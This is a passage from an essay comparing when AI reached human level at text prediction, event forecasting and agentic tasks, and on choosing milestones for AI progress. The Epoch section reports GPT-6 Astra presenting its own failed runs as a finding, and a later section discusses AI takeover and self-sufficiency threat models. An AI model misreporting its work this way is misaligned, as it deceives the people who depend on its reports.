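| Claude Opus 5 | +1.28 | 33.5% | 37.7% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | +0.19 | 24.1% | 19.7% | 12.3% |
| Kimi K3 | −0.66 | 36.6% | 26.7% | 2.8% |

In Li and colleagues' comparison of four AI advisers, the best forecaster gave the worst advice. They conclude that useful advice depends on inferring hidden facts and predicting interventions, which ordinary forecasting scores don't measure. Their figures support the claim about hidden facts more than the one about interventions, since GPT-5.6 Sol gave the most useful advice but had the lowest overall score for predicting interventions. Four advisers are too few to show which skill matters most. In one game, Claude Opus 5 noticed that the agent was treating a possible defeat as certain and told it to spend its remaining gold on one fortified defender, which saved two cities.

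Alexander suggests that the gaps between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasting may be similar in Freeciv and the real world, even though the real world is harder to forecast. I'm not sure about this, because when a researcher edits a saved game, nothing inside the game caused the edit. Real governments and gate operators act for reasons, and those reasons often make the historical record misleading about the effects of their actions.

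### Models that treat their own actions as evidence

An agent built from a predictor can wrongly treat actions it chose as events it merely observed. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) studied models that learn from records of skilled agents and then act by predicting what such an agent would do next.

Suppose a model learns from the river town's log, which lists the gate's position and any floods but not the weather. The operators opened the gate on half of all days, so the model does too. It then reads its own action in the log and predicts floods as if it had checked the weather before acting. In the records, an open gate usually meant heavy rain, so after opening the gate the model predicts a flood with probability 0.18, when the real risk is 0.1. After keeping the gate closed, it infers that the day is dry and predicts 0.06,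 when the real risk is 0.3.

Douglas and colleagues call this an *auto-suggestive delusion*, a term from earlier work on the problem. A language model can do something similar when it doesn't know who wrote a research paper. It guesses "Maxwell", reads the guess back as part of the text, and continues as if Maxwell were known to be the author.

A bigger model or a longer log wouldn't help, because the model already predicts the operators perfectly. Training it on records of its own actions does help, because it chooses whether to open the gate without information about the weather. In those records, floods occurred on 10 per cent of the days when it opened the gate and 30 per cent of the days when it didn't, which are the interventional probabilities.

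To test this, the researchers trained a small model on records of experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. The experts knew the whole code, but the model couldn't see the settings for five of the switches, which changed from game to game. The model learned that experts always succeed, so it expected its own guesses to open the lock. Further training on its own attempts cut the measure of this delusion from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent, since it still didn't know the code. A model trained only on random attempts succeeded 0.05 per cent of the time, so the expert records were very useful despite producing false confidence.

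A predictive model can make a related mistake about its own future choices. Consider a card game in which a player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time whatever follows, and everything else loses, so the best plan is three diamonds. Suppose a model is trained on players who choose at random and is then asked to play like a winner. One game in eight is a win with three diamonds and two in eight are wins that start with a heart, so the model starts with a heart two-thirds of the time. It rarely opens with a diamond because random players who did so usually picked a heart later and lost, although the model itself would go on to play the other two diamonds.

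If the developer repeatedly retrains the model on its own winning games, the share of games that start with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues proved that repeating this retraining leads to an optimal strategy in any game of this general kind, as long as the original model gives every action a nonzero probability. When the model moved first in noughts and crosses against a random opponent, two rounds of retraining raised its average score from 0.71 to 0.83, where 1 is a win and 0.5 a draw.

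Practice gives a model information about the effects of its own actions that records of people's actions may not contain. This helps explain why turning language models into agents took reinforcement learning as well as better text prediction.

### Agents that cope with change

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that copes with disturbances must have learned an approximate causal model of whatever affects its success. The closer the agent comes to the best possible performance, the more accurate the model must be.

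The river town shows why. Suppose an agent can't see today's weather but knows that heavy rain falls on a fraction *r* of days. Opening the gate costs 15, and it saves 40*r* on average because it cuts the flood risk by 0.4 on days with heavy rain, so it is worth doing when *r* is above 0.375. An agent that decides correctly in both wet and dry climates must start opening the gate at that point, and an observer who knows the costs can calculate the gate's effect of 0.4 from where the agent switches. An agent that relied on the old rates of 0.18 and 0.06 would keep the gate closed however wet the climate became.

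### Getting causal answers from a forecaster

The experts who spoke to Alexander replied that a causal forecast is basically a combination of conditional forecasts. A forecaster can estimate the outcome of each action in each set of circumstances, then weight the estimates by how common those circumstances are, as in the formula for P(y | do(x)). If the town's log included the weather, a forecaster could learn the risks of 0.2, 0.6 and 0 from it and combine them into 0.1 and 0.3. Ten yes-or-no circumstances would make 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a person to estimate, but an AI system could estimate them all at a higher computing cost.

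Tournaments even reward forecasters for finding the right circumstances to take into account. A forecaster who knows both the weather and the gate's position gets an expected Brier score of 0.084, compared with 0.102 for one who knows only the gate's position (lower is better). Forecasters may therefore learn the causal answer while trying to improve their scores.

But the reply works only if the circumstances include everything important that affects both the action and the outcome. If the log leaves out the weather, it also fits a different story, in which the operators toss a coin each day to decide whether to open the gate, and opening it raises the flood risk from 0.06 to 0.18. Both stories predict the same log, so no scoring rule could tell them apart, even though they imply opposite decisions about the gate.

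The forecaster also has to avoid matching days by the action's consequences. If it compared only days with the same depth of water in the streets, opening the gate would seem useless, because the gate helps by keeping water out of the streets. The log also has to include examples of each action in each set of circumstances. If the operators had opened the gate on every day of heavy rain, the log would contain no evidence about leaving it closed in heavy rain. Adding more circumstances makes such gaps more likely, since three years of daily records spread over 1,024 combinations leave about one day for each.

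General knowledge can fill some of these gaps. *Looking Ahead*, part of a textbook on AI, states that observational data can't predict the effects of actions without expert knowledge to supplement it. It adds that an agent can't learn to make decisions in the world from text or video alone. That second claim seems too strong for language models, because a lot of text reports the results of other people's experiments or explains how things such as flood gates work.

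FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* gives an example of a misleading forecast in which the fault lay in the question, not in the model's causal understanding. Claude Opus 5 put the chance that AI would cause more than $1 billion of damage at 62 per cent if a US law paused frontier AI training before the end of 2026, and at 8 per cent otherwise. It gave the law only a 1.5 per cent chance, and its reasoning was that Congress would probably pass it only after some great shock, not that a pause would cause disasters. A policymaker who saw only the two damage estimates would wrongly conclude that the model expected a pause to make such damage more likely.

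FutureSearch therefore sells two kinds of forecast. Its *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* recommends conditional forecasts for conditions that the user doesn't control, such as why a government restricted an AI model. For the user's own choices, the company offers "decision forecasts", which ask the model to imagine advising the decision maker and to forecast the result of each option. These are for cases where a particular person is deciding, supplies the context, will decide soon and can't easily reverse the decision. Decisions about grants usually meet these conditions, but decisions about laws don't. The conditions make sense because a forecaster who already knows who is choosing and why learns less about the rest of the world from the choice itself.

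FutureSearch thinks its method works as well as a great human adviser, based on the reasoning it has seen. The track record it cites is for the underlying forecaster, and FutureSearch doesn't compare its causal forecasts with measured effects. It also says it has no general solution.

### Overlap without containment

This weakens the near-subset claim that a general agent also needs nearly everything a forecaster needs. An agent that controls the gate needs the effects of its actions, 0.1 and 0.3. Forecasting floods from the gate's position under the old operators requires 0.18 and 0.06, which also depend on the operators' habits. If the town replaced the operators with a coin toss, the observed rates would change to 0.1 and 0.3, even though the gate worked as before. Neither pair can be calculated from the other without further information, so neither skill includes the other.

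Both skills draw on knowledge of how rain and the gate cause floods, and in language models the overlap may be large. The overall scores in Li and colleagues' study had correlations of 0.79 to 0.95 with three real-world forecasting leaderboards. But each comparison had only four to six models, and the overall score included ordinary forecasting.

The near-subset claim is more plausible for agents that have to work among people, because they need to predict other people's habits. But we can learn about agents from it only if the forecasting milestone includes the effects of actions. Parity with superforecasters on ordinary questions shows that AI can predict a world shaped by others, but an agent also has to predict how its own actions will change that world.

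## Which came first: text prediction, agents or event forecasting

The arguments so far do not establish the order. Dates can help if they mark when systems became able to do something, which may be years before anyone measured it.

### Text prediction passed people by about 2019

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) used two online games to measure how well people predict text. In the first, 60 players guessed each token (a word or a piece of one) in passages from web pages before seeing it. They made 18,530 guesses and were right 29 per cent of the time on average, while GPT-3 was right 56 per cent of the time. Every player did worse than GPT-Neo-125M, a model less than a thousandth of GPT-3's size.

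Practice didn't help much. Seven players each made more than 500 guesses over roughly five hours and still scored between 26 and 32 per cent. Some of the gap may come from the odd way models split up words, because it shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole words.

Guessing the likeliest token is also not quite what models train to do, which is to give a probability to every possible token. Nobody can write down 50,000 probabilities, so the second game used pairs. Its 54 players saw a passage and two candidate tokens, the real one and one that the model GPT-2-small had generated, and chose one of 11 probabilities between 1 and 99 per cent. If a player thinks each token *x* is *r(x)* times as likely as the true token *y*, the player's probability for *y* must be

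$$P(y) = \frac{1}{\sum_x r(x)}$$

The sum includes *y* itself, with a ratio of 1. If there were only two other possibilities, each half as likely as *y*, the sum would be 2 and the probability of *y* would be 1/2. The researchers estimated the full sum from a sample of alternatives.

People again did worse than GPT-2-small. Shlegeris and colleagues accept that this is partly because people are bad at stating accurate probabilities, so the second game may understate how well people predict text. But people also did worse in the first game and in an earlier comparison on a podcast transcript, where they guessed 28 per cent of words correctly and GPT-2 guessed 36 per cent.

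GPT-2 dates from 2019, so models had probably overtaken people about three years before this study. In 2020, commenters debated what a future "GPT-6" could do if it predicted text almost as well as a person, but existing models were already past that point. A presentation from the same year had suggested that people were still better, putting their *perplexity* at 12 and GPT-3's at 20.5. A perplexity of 12 means being as uncertain as someone choosing among 12 equally likely options. According to Shlegeris and colleagues, the human figure came from fitting a curve to much weaker models and extending it far beyond the data.

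GPT-2 predicted text better than people do, even though it wrote much worse. This is possible because predicting text requires weighing all the ways an unknown author might have continued, including rare names and odd punctuation, rather than finding one sensible continuation.

### How long a task an agent can finish

The best-known measure of progress in agents comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a model's *50 per cent time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete half the time. METR works it out in three steps:

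1. Skilled professionals attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. The length of a task is the average time (a geometric mean) of the people who succeeded.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and a program checks the results.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task.

The curve has the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/H)^b}$$

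where *t* is the length of the task, *H* is the time horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With *H* at 12 hours and *b* at 0.6, an agent would complete 82 per cent of one-hour tasks, 50 per cent of 12-hour tasks and 30 per cent of 48-hour tasks.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not the agent's working time, which is usually several times shorter than a person's. An agent also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every task at its horizon. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

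| Model | Release | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 50 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | nearly 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

The first three figures come from an emptysqua.re blog review of METR's original paper, and the last two from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, so the early and late figures don't come from exactly the same test. Going from 2 seconds to 12 hours takes about 14 doublings, or one every six months over seven years.

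GPT-2 could already predict text better than people, but it could complete only tasks that take a person a couple of seconds.

The measure has become less precise as models have improved. Cotra, who works at METR, gives Opus 4.6 a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. There are few very long tasks to test models on. According to METR (2026), 31 of the 228 tasks in the enlarged set take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

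METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) cites an estimate that puts the frontier time horizon on 1 September at 26.7 hours, even at the stricter level of 80 per cent success. That figure was extrapolated from scores on other benchmarks, not measured directly.

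### Where agents still fall short

METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can check the results, but most jobs are messier. The research group Epoch AI therefore tested models on tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standard it expects of employees.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Epoch would hand over a task only if a model met every requirement, and its staff would have rejected or revised all of this work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited answer length so tightly that 22 per cent of runs produced no answer, then presented the failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Hong and colleagues had already dropped one task, making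 a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right first time.

Epoch repeated the tests in November with newer models. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. But two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre.

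OpenAI's internal figures show a similar gap. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, OpenAI reported how agents had done on real work from its staff. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided and failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on the systems that run models.

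Naam argues from this data that charts like METR's badly mislead people about what AI can do. OpenAI's own figure for 80 per cent success implies a real-world horizon of about 12 minutes, and the 26.7-hour estimate is 133 times as long. But the 80 per cent level exaggerates the difference. If one in seven of the jobs that staff hand over is impossible as described, an agent has to succeed at 93 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall. If more than one in five were impossible, nobody could reach 80 per cent on tasks of any length.

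The 50 per cent level is less sensitive to this. If METR's curve passes through 80 per cent at 12 minutes and 46 per cent at about three hours, it crosses 50 per cent at a little over two hours. This rough estimate, based on two published figures, suggests that agents in late 2026 could do about half of the two-hour tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave them. That is far below their results on METR's tasks but well beyond what a text predictor of 2020 could do.

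### The three dates together

| Task | First evidence of human-level performance | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | GPT-2 (2019), though the main comparison with people came in 2022 | Far better than people |
| Event forecasting | Parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, May to July 2026 | About level with the best people |
| Multi-step action | Half of software tasks that take a professional one to two hours, first half of 2025 | Past 16 hours on some estimates for checkable software tasks, but below Epoch's employee standard |

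Next-token prediction preceded agency by about six years. AI matched the best human forecasters of events only in 2026, when agents were already completing software tasks that take a professional a working day. If finishing such tasks counts as agency, event forecasting did not come first.

### Why event forecasting came later

One explanation is that AI learns fastest where it quickly finds out whether it was right. Text is ideal because the next word is already on the page, so a model can make a thousand predictions from a thousand-token article and have them all graded at once. Code is nearly as good when a program can test it. Forecasts of events take much longer to check. The Forecasting Research Institute waits 50 days before ranking a new system on its main leaderboard, and in that time a coding agent that gets a test result every ten minutes would get 7,200 results.

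Results for events are also noisier than results for software tests, where a failure usually points to a real fault. If each event has a true chance of 0.7, a forecaster who says 0.9 has an expected Brier score 0.04 worse than one who says 0.7, but it takes about 84 independent questions to distinguish that gap from chance (at two standard errors). If the forecaster says 0.75 instead of 0.9, it takes about 1,340.

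The best support for this explanation comes from differences among the tasks agents do. In an essay for Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Dwarkesh Patel argued that agents would be slow to master long computer tasks such as preparing a company's taxes. He wrote that an agent might have to work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded, and that developers had large collections of text to train on but none of recorded computer use. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that people often learn by judging their own results and that AI systems could do the same. He accepted that models were still worse at this than people and learned less from each attempt.

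METR's November results also showed that models are still weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America, which reports that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. METR's staff considered none of the AI evaluations designed by models useful, but the newest models were improving at this, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar". METR (2026) found Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, but thought it unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

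Slow feedback can't be the whole explanation for forecasting, because developers can train a model on events that have already happened, as Turtel and colleagues did, as long as the model hasn't seen the outcomes. This removes the delay, but the feedback is still noisy, and developers can use only events that took place after the model's training text ends.

A second explanation is that good forecasting had to wait for agents, because forecasting systems rely on them to search for evidence. Forecasts do get much worse without search, but the system that reached parity in July 2026 follows a largely fixed series of stages, so it may need much less agency than a long software task does. The timing doesn't settle the question, because the same underlying models were improving at search, coding and probability judgements at the same time. A cleaner test would be to give old and new models the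 same evidence and compare their forecasts. If the new models' lead were as large as it is when each model does its own searches, better search couldn't be the reason for it.

The third explanation is that the human standards differ. AI forecasters had to match people selected for exceptional accuracy, while agents only had to match skilled workers. ForecastBench's results correspond to Brier scores of about 0.138 for ordinary people and 0.097 for superforecasters. At the earlier rate of AI progress, about 0.015 a year, closing that gap would take nearly three years, which is longer than the roughly 15 months between o3's release and parity with superforecasters.

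The higher standard could therefore explain the whole delay. The calculation is crude and covers only the best specialised systems. Language models with no special tuning still scored slightly below ordinary people in autumn 2026. Even so, the difference in standards seems the best explanation of why forecasting appears to come after agents. Fast feedback seems to better explain why text prediction came so far ahead of both.

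### How far the dates can be compared

Text prediction came first under almost any standard. The players in Shlegeris and colleagues' study were not champions, and the researchers thought some people might beat a medium-sized model with enough practice. But they considered it very unlikely that even the best people could beat a much larger model. GPT-3 came out in 2020, so a stricter standard would move the date by a year or two, not six.

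The date for agents is less exact because it depends on METR's estimates of how long each task takes a person. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changes by less than 10 per cent under different treatments of the human data. But if METR's sample of people were systematically fast or slow by about as much as individuals differ, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3. At a doubling time of four to seven months, this would shift the date of any given horizon by about five to eight months. Counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28 to 47 per cent and make the dates up to four months earlier.

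Equal proportional increases in the time tasks take humans are not equally hard for AI either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Someone who counts a 30-minute horizon as human-level action is choosing a point that models passed quickly, and will get an earlier date than someone who chooses a full working day.

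These uncertainties are large compared with the 15 months between agents and event forecasting, and a higher standard for agents reverses the order. By November 2026, the best AI forecasters had already matched superforecasters, but agents did not yet meet the standard Epoch applies to its employees. Anson Ho, an Epoch researcher, had earlier tried to automate his own job. AI failed every task, but he expected that to change by the end of the decade. If he is right, AI could match the best human forecasters several years before it can do an Epoch researcher's job.

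## Which milestones forecasts of AI progress should track

Whether AI forecasters or AI agents reached human level first depends on the standard used for each. Anyone who forecasts AI progress has to choose such standards, and even a correct forecast may be useless if its standard is badly chosen.

### What makes a milestone useful

A good milestone meets four conditions. People can agree on whether a system has reached it, no system can reach it by a trick or a fluke, it comes early enough for people to act on it, and it is relevant to consequences they care about.

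The milestone "a computer writes a published book" fails the second condition. A program called Racter did this in 1984 with *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a book of stories, poems and imagined conversations. Much of it was grammatical but meaningless, and it attracted readers only because a computer had written it. Any milestone of the form "an AI does X for the first time" has this weakness. For example, a program could make its first unaided contribution to open-source software by correcting a spelling mistake in the documentation.

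A milestone is more useful if it requires repeated success on a random sample of tasks. For example, the milestone could be that software maintainers accept an AI's repairs for half of a random sample of the faults users report. But AI systems will repair the easy faults first, leaving harder ones to sample from, so an AI might improve and still get the same score.

The conditions can also conflict. Tests are easiest to grade when the page contains everything the candidate needs, but such tests often leave out the hard part of a job. GPT-4 passed the bar exam without the memory or reliability that a practising lawyer needs. Early warning conflicts with importance. Water in the streets matters a great deal to the river town, but by then it is too late to open the flood gate. A reading from an upstream gauge is a more useful milestone, although it matters only because it warns of a flood.

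### Artificial general intelligence and transformative AI

The most popular forecasting target is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined in 2018 as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". People disagree about whether AGI has arrived. The economist Tyler Cowen thought OpenAI's o3 was AGI, and the policy writer Dean Ball said much the same of Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra argued in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that Opus 4.5 wasn't AGI, because it still couldn't do some useful things that people do, such as running a vending machine at a profit.

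*Transformative AI* is a term from the grant maker Open Philanthropy for AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. This milestone is important, but it is unclear when it counts as reached. If this year's AI would take ten years to transform the economy and next year's would take one, next year's AI would cause the change even though this year's was already capable of it. The transformation, like a jump in economic growth, also depends on more than AI, and anyone who waits to see it gets no warning.

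Soon after the release of o3 in 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan argued more broadly in their newsletter AI Snake Oil that AGI isn't a milestone at all. They contrasted it with the first nuclear weapon, which had undeniably exploded and changed the world almost immediately. They don't expect the arrival of AGI to be as clear or its effects as immediate.

Their main reason is *diffusion*, the spread of a technology through the economy. Electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to spread, because businesses had to develop products, train staff and reorganise their work. If AI spreads the same way, businesses and governments will have no reason to act differently on the day a company announces that it has built AGI.

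Kapoor and Narayanan also find a fault in each kind of definition. OpenAI's definition is about AI's impact, which no laboratory test can measure. For example, whether AI outperforms medical researchers depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people. Other definitions require a humanlike understanding of the world, which is hard to check. The most common ones set a benchmark score, and developers can build systems that reach it without being very useful in practice.

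### The reply from automated research

People who expect AI to automate AI research reply that AI's most important early effects need very little diffusion. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. AI companies are already automating as much of their own research as they can, and they could buy or build other parts of their supply chain if suppliers were slow to adopt AI.

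More recently, METR estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and that it attributes perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. If this is right, AI is already speeding up its own development while most other industries are still working out how to use it.

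Kapoor and Narayanan partly anticipated this argument. They accept that they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, and they want early-warning systems for it. They object that definitions of AGI don't track self-improvement, since AGI could arrive long before it or long after. The two sides agree on this point, and it is a good reason to prefer milestones about AI research to milestones about AGI.

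They still disagree about what would follow. Kapoor and Narayanan expect shortages of computing power and real-world data to limit any acceleration, and the rest of the economy to change at human speed. METR's figure doesn't settle this. Doubling the pace of research would fit ten years of AI progress into five, but it wouldn't shorten the time a hospital takes to change how it treats patients.

### A scale instead of a threshold

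*Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) replaces the single threshold for AGI with a scale. A system counts as a *t-AGI* if it can do the majority of cognitive tasks better than most experts in the field could when allowed time *t* per task.

| Time *t* | Tasks at this level |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Recognising objects in images, answering trivia questions |
| 1 minute | Answering questions about a short text, looking up facts |
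| 1 hour | Sitting exams, writing short articles, giving legal opinions |
| 1 day | Negotiating business deals, developing new apps |
| 1 month | Founding a start-up, supervising large projects |
| 1 year | Almost everything |

In 2023 Ngo thought that existing systems were 1-second AGIs, close to 1-minute AGIs and a couple of years away from 1-hour AGIs. When pressed for a rate, he guessed that *t* would grow tenfold every year and a half. Kokotajlo replied that growth would speed up, because systems that could do any half-hour task would automate a lot of AI research.

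METR's time horizon is the closest thing to a measurement of this scale, though it mainly covers software. It has doubled every six months on average since 2019, which means a tenfold increase every 20 months, close to Ngo's guess. But in April 2026 Kokotajlo put the current doubling time at 4 months and the forecaster Eli Lifland put it at 4.5, or a tenfold increase every 13 to 15 months. So Kokotajlo's expectation of faster growth has held up well so far.

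Tasks of the same length can differ enormously in difficulty, which is the main problem with the scale. One commenter on *Clarifying and predicting AGI* compared summarising a 10,000-page book with designing a new kind of laser sensor. Each might take a person a month, but only the design work requires developing a set of new concepts. Ngo accepted that AI wouldn't become able to do all one-month tasks at once, but expected this to happen over a shorter period than one might otherwise think.

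AI's time horizons now look very different depending on the task and the success rate. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the AI safety group Redwood Research expects that by the end of 2026 AI will complete half of software tasks that are easy to check, need few new ideas and would take a person years or even decades. At 90 per cent reliability, it expects a horizon of only hours or days on the same kind of task. Naam calculates that horizons extrapolated from benchmarks, at 80 per cent reliability, are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own staff's work and 41 times as long as Google's. A forecast that "AI will do month-long tasks by 2027" could therefore be years too late or years too early, depending on which tasks and success rate it refers to.

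### The Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts a milestone called the *Automated Coder*, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone is useful to track because it is close to an important consequence, faster AI research, but still comes before the largest effects.

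The difficulty is that no company will ever face this choice, so forecasters have to infer the answer from other measures. One is *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, suggest a simple model in which uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If *U* is today's uplift, *U\** is the uplift of an Automated Coder and *d* is the doubling time, the wait is

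$$t = d \times \log_2\frac{U^* - 1}{U - 1}$$

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's central estimates were a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of 5 months. This gives 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive around May 2028.

The answer depends heavily on today's uplift, which nobody knows very well. A survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026 gave an average of 4, while the lowest figure from a METR study was 1.04. METR thought its figure was too low, because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it.

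| Uplift in August 2026 | Wait for the Automated Coder | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 2 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 1.04 | 44 months | Spring 2030 |

Forecasters who agree on the rate of progress can still produce forecasts two and a half years apart if they disagree about the current state of AI.

The group also uses METR's time horizon and AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but the same people chose the inputs for all three and acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. The time horizon method is also uncertain because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. In April, Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*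 (2026). Part of the change came from cutting the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 was impressive. At a doubling time of four months, that cut alone brings the date forward by about six months.

### A self-sufficient AI population

In January 2026, Cotra proposed a much more demanding milestone, a *completely self-sufficient AI population*. This is a set of AI systems, along with the chips, power stations, factories and robots that support them, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The AI systems would have to repair their own buildings, mine quartz for silicon and find new energy sources when the old ones ran out.

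AI systems could not become self-sufficient by a fluke. Self-sufficiency is also directly connected to the danger, because AI systems that killed everyone before reaching it would destroy themselves too. The milestone depends on how widely people use AI as well as on what AI can do. That would usually be a drawback, but Cotra sees it as an advantage here because forecasting the milestone reveals an important disagreement about whether AI companies will automate their own supply chains.

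However, this milestone comes very late as a warning. Cotra says that people shouldn't wait for it before protecting themselves, and that AI might take over the world while still depending on people for physical work. It would also be hard to date, because a few humans might keep working in parts of the supply chain for a long time without anybody knowing whether AI systems could replace them.

Current forecasts for these milestones and two related ones are:

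| Milestone | Forecaster and date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Median of mid-2028 |
| Automated Coder | Lifland, April 2026 | Median of mid-2030 |
| Automated Coder | Halstead, August 2026 | 60 per cent by January 2030, 80 per cent by January 2035 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Likely in 2027 |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 35 to 65 per cent before 2028 |
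| Self-sufficient AI population | Cotra, January 2026 | Possible within five years, more likely than not within ten |

A company has a *Superhuman AI Researcher* when it would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human researchers without AI. *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. All three November forecasters now expect AI to replace researchers, not only programmers, in 2027, so the earlier dates for the Automated Coder look outdated.

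METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress was the biggest reason for the change. In August, the chance of so large a speed-up from AI by November was below 4 per cent in even the most aggressive of the group's models. Lifland and colleagues then tried several simple extrapolations, which put the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate for November, gives a median of February 2027. The new dates are fragile because they depend so heavily on one uncertain estimate, although the simple extrapolations mostly support the group's conclusion.

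### What parity with superforecasters would add

Parity with superforecasters does well on the first condition because tournaments can test it on hundreds of questions. A system is less likely to reach parity by luck than to get a single famous prediction right by luck, though it can score well by copying market prices.

A forecasting milestone also provides evidence about an AI's judgement that coding milestones don't. An AI can run tests on its code, but it can't check its reasoning about a ceasefire until the ceasefire holds or fails. To forecast well, it has to decide which evidence matters and how far to trust it. An AI that matches superforecasters at this has a skill that people need in many jobs where results can't be checked quickly.

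The most direct consequence is for decision support. Hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, and prediction markets cover only a small selection of questions, as Alexander points out. A flood agency could now ask an AI forecaster about every bridge in its district, which would never have been worth a team's time. But the agency may not act on the answers. Alexander notes that politicians are hard to persuade to take forecasts seriously, so Kapoor and Narayanan's point about diffusion applies to this milestone too.

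Beating the market is a version of the prediction milestone that is difficult to fake, because a trader who copies the price earns nothing. But it will get harder as AI traders correct the prices, so a forecaster's profits could fall for years even as its predictions improve. Similarly, an AI that gets better at repairs could keep the same score if only difficult faults remain.

Forecasting parity doesn't measure most of what makes an agent useful or dangerous. A system can reach it without thinking of options, coping with a setback or carrying out a plan. The tournaments also contain few questions about the effects of a decision. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute expects better measurements of conditional forecasting within a few months. A separate milestone for conditional questions would be more informative about agents than parity on ordinary ones.

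### One composite milestone or several parts

Suppose an agent completes a project only if it predicts the results of its actions well enough, makes a workable plan and carries it out. Suppose also that success at each part is independent of success at the others.

| Prediction | Planning | Execution | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.41 |
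| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.73 |

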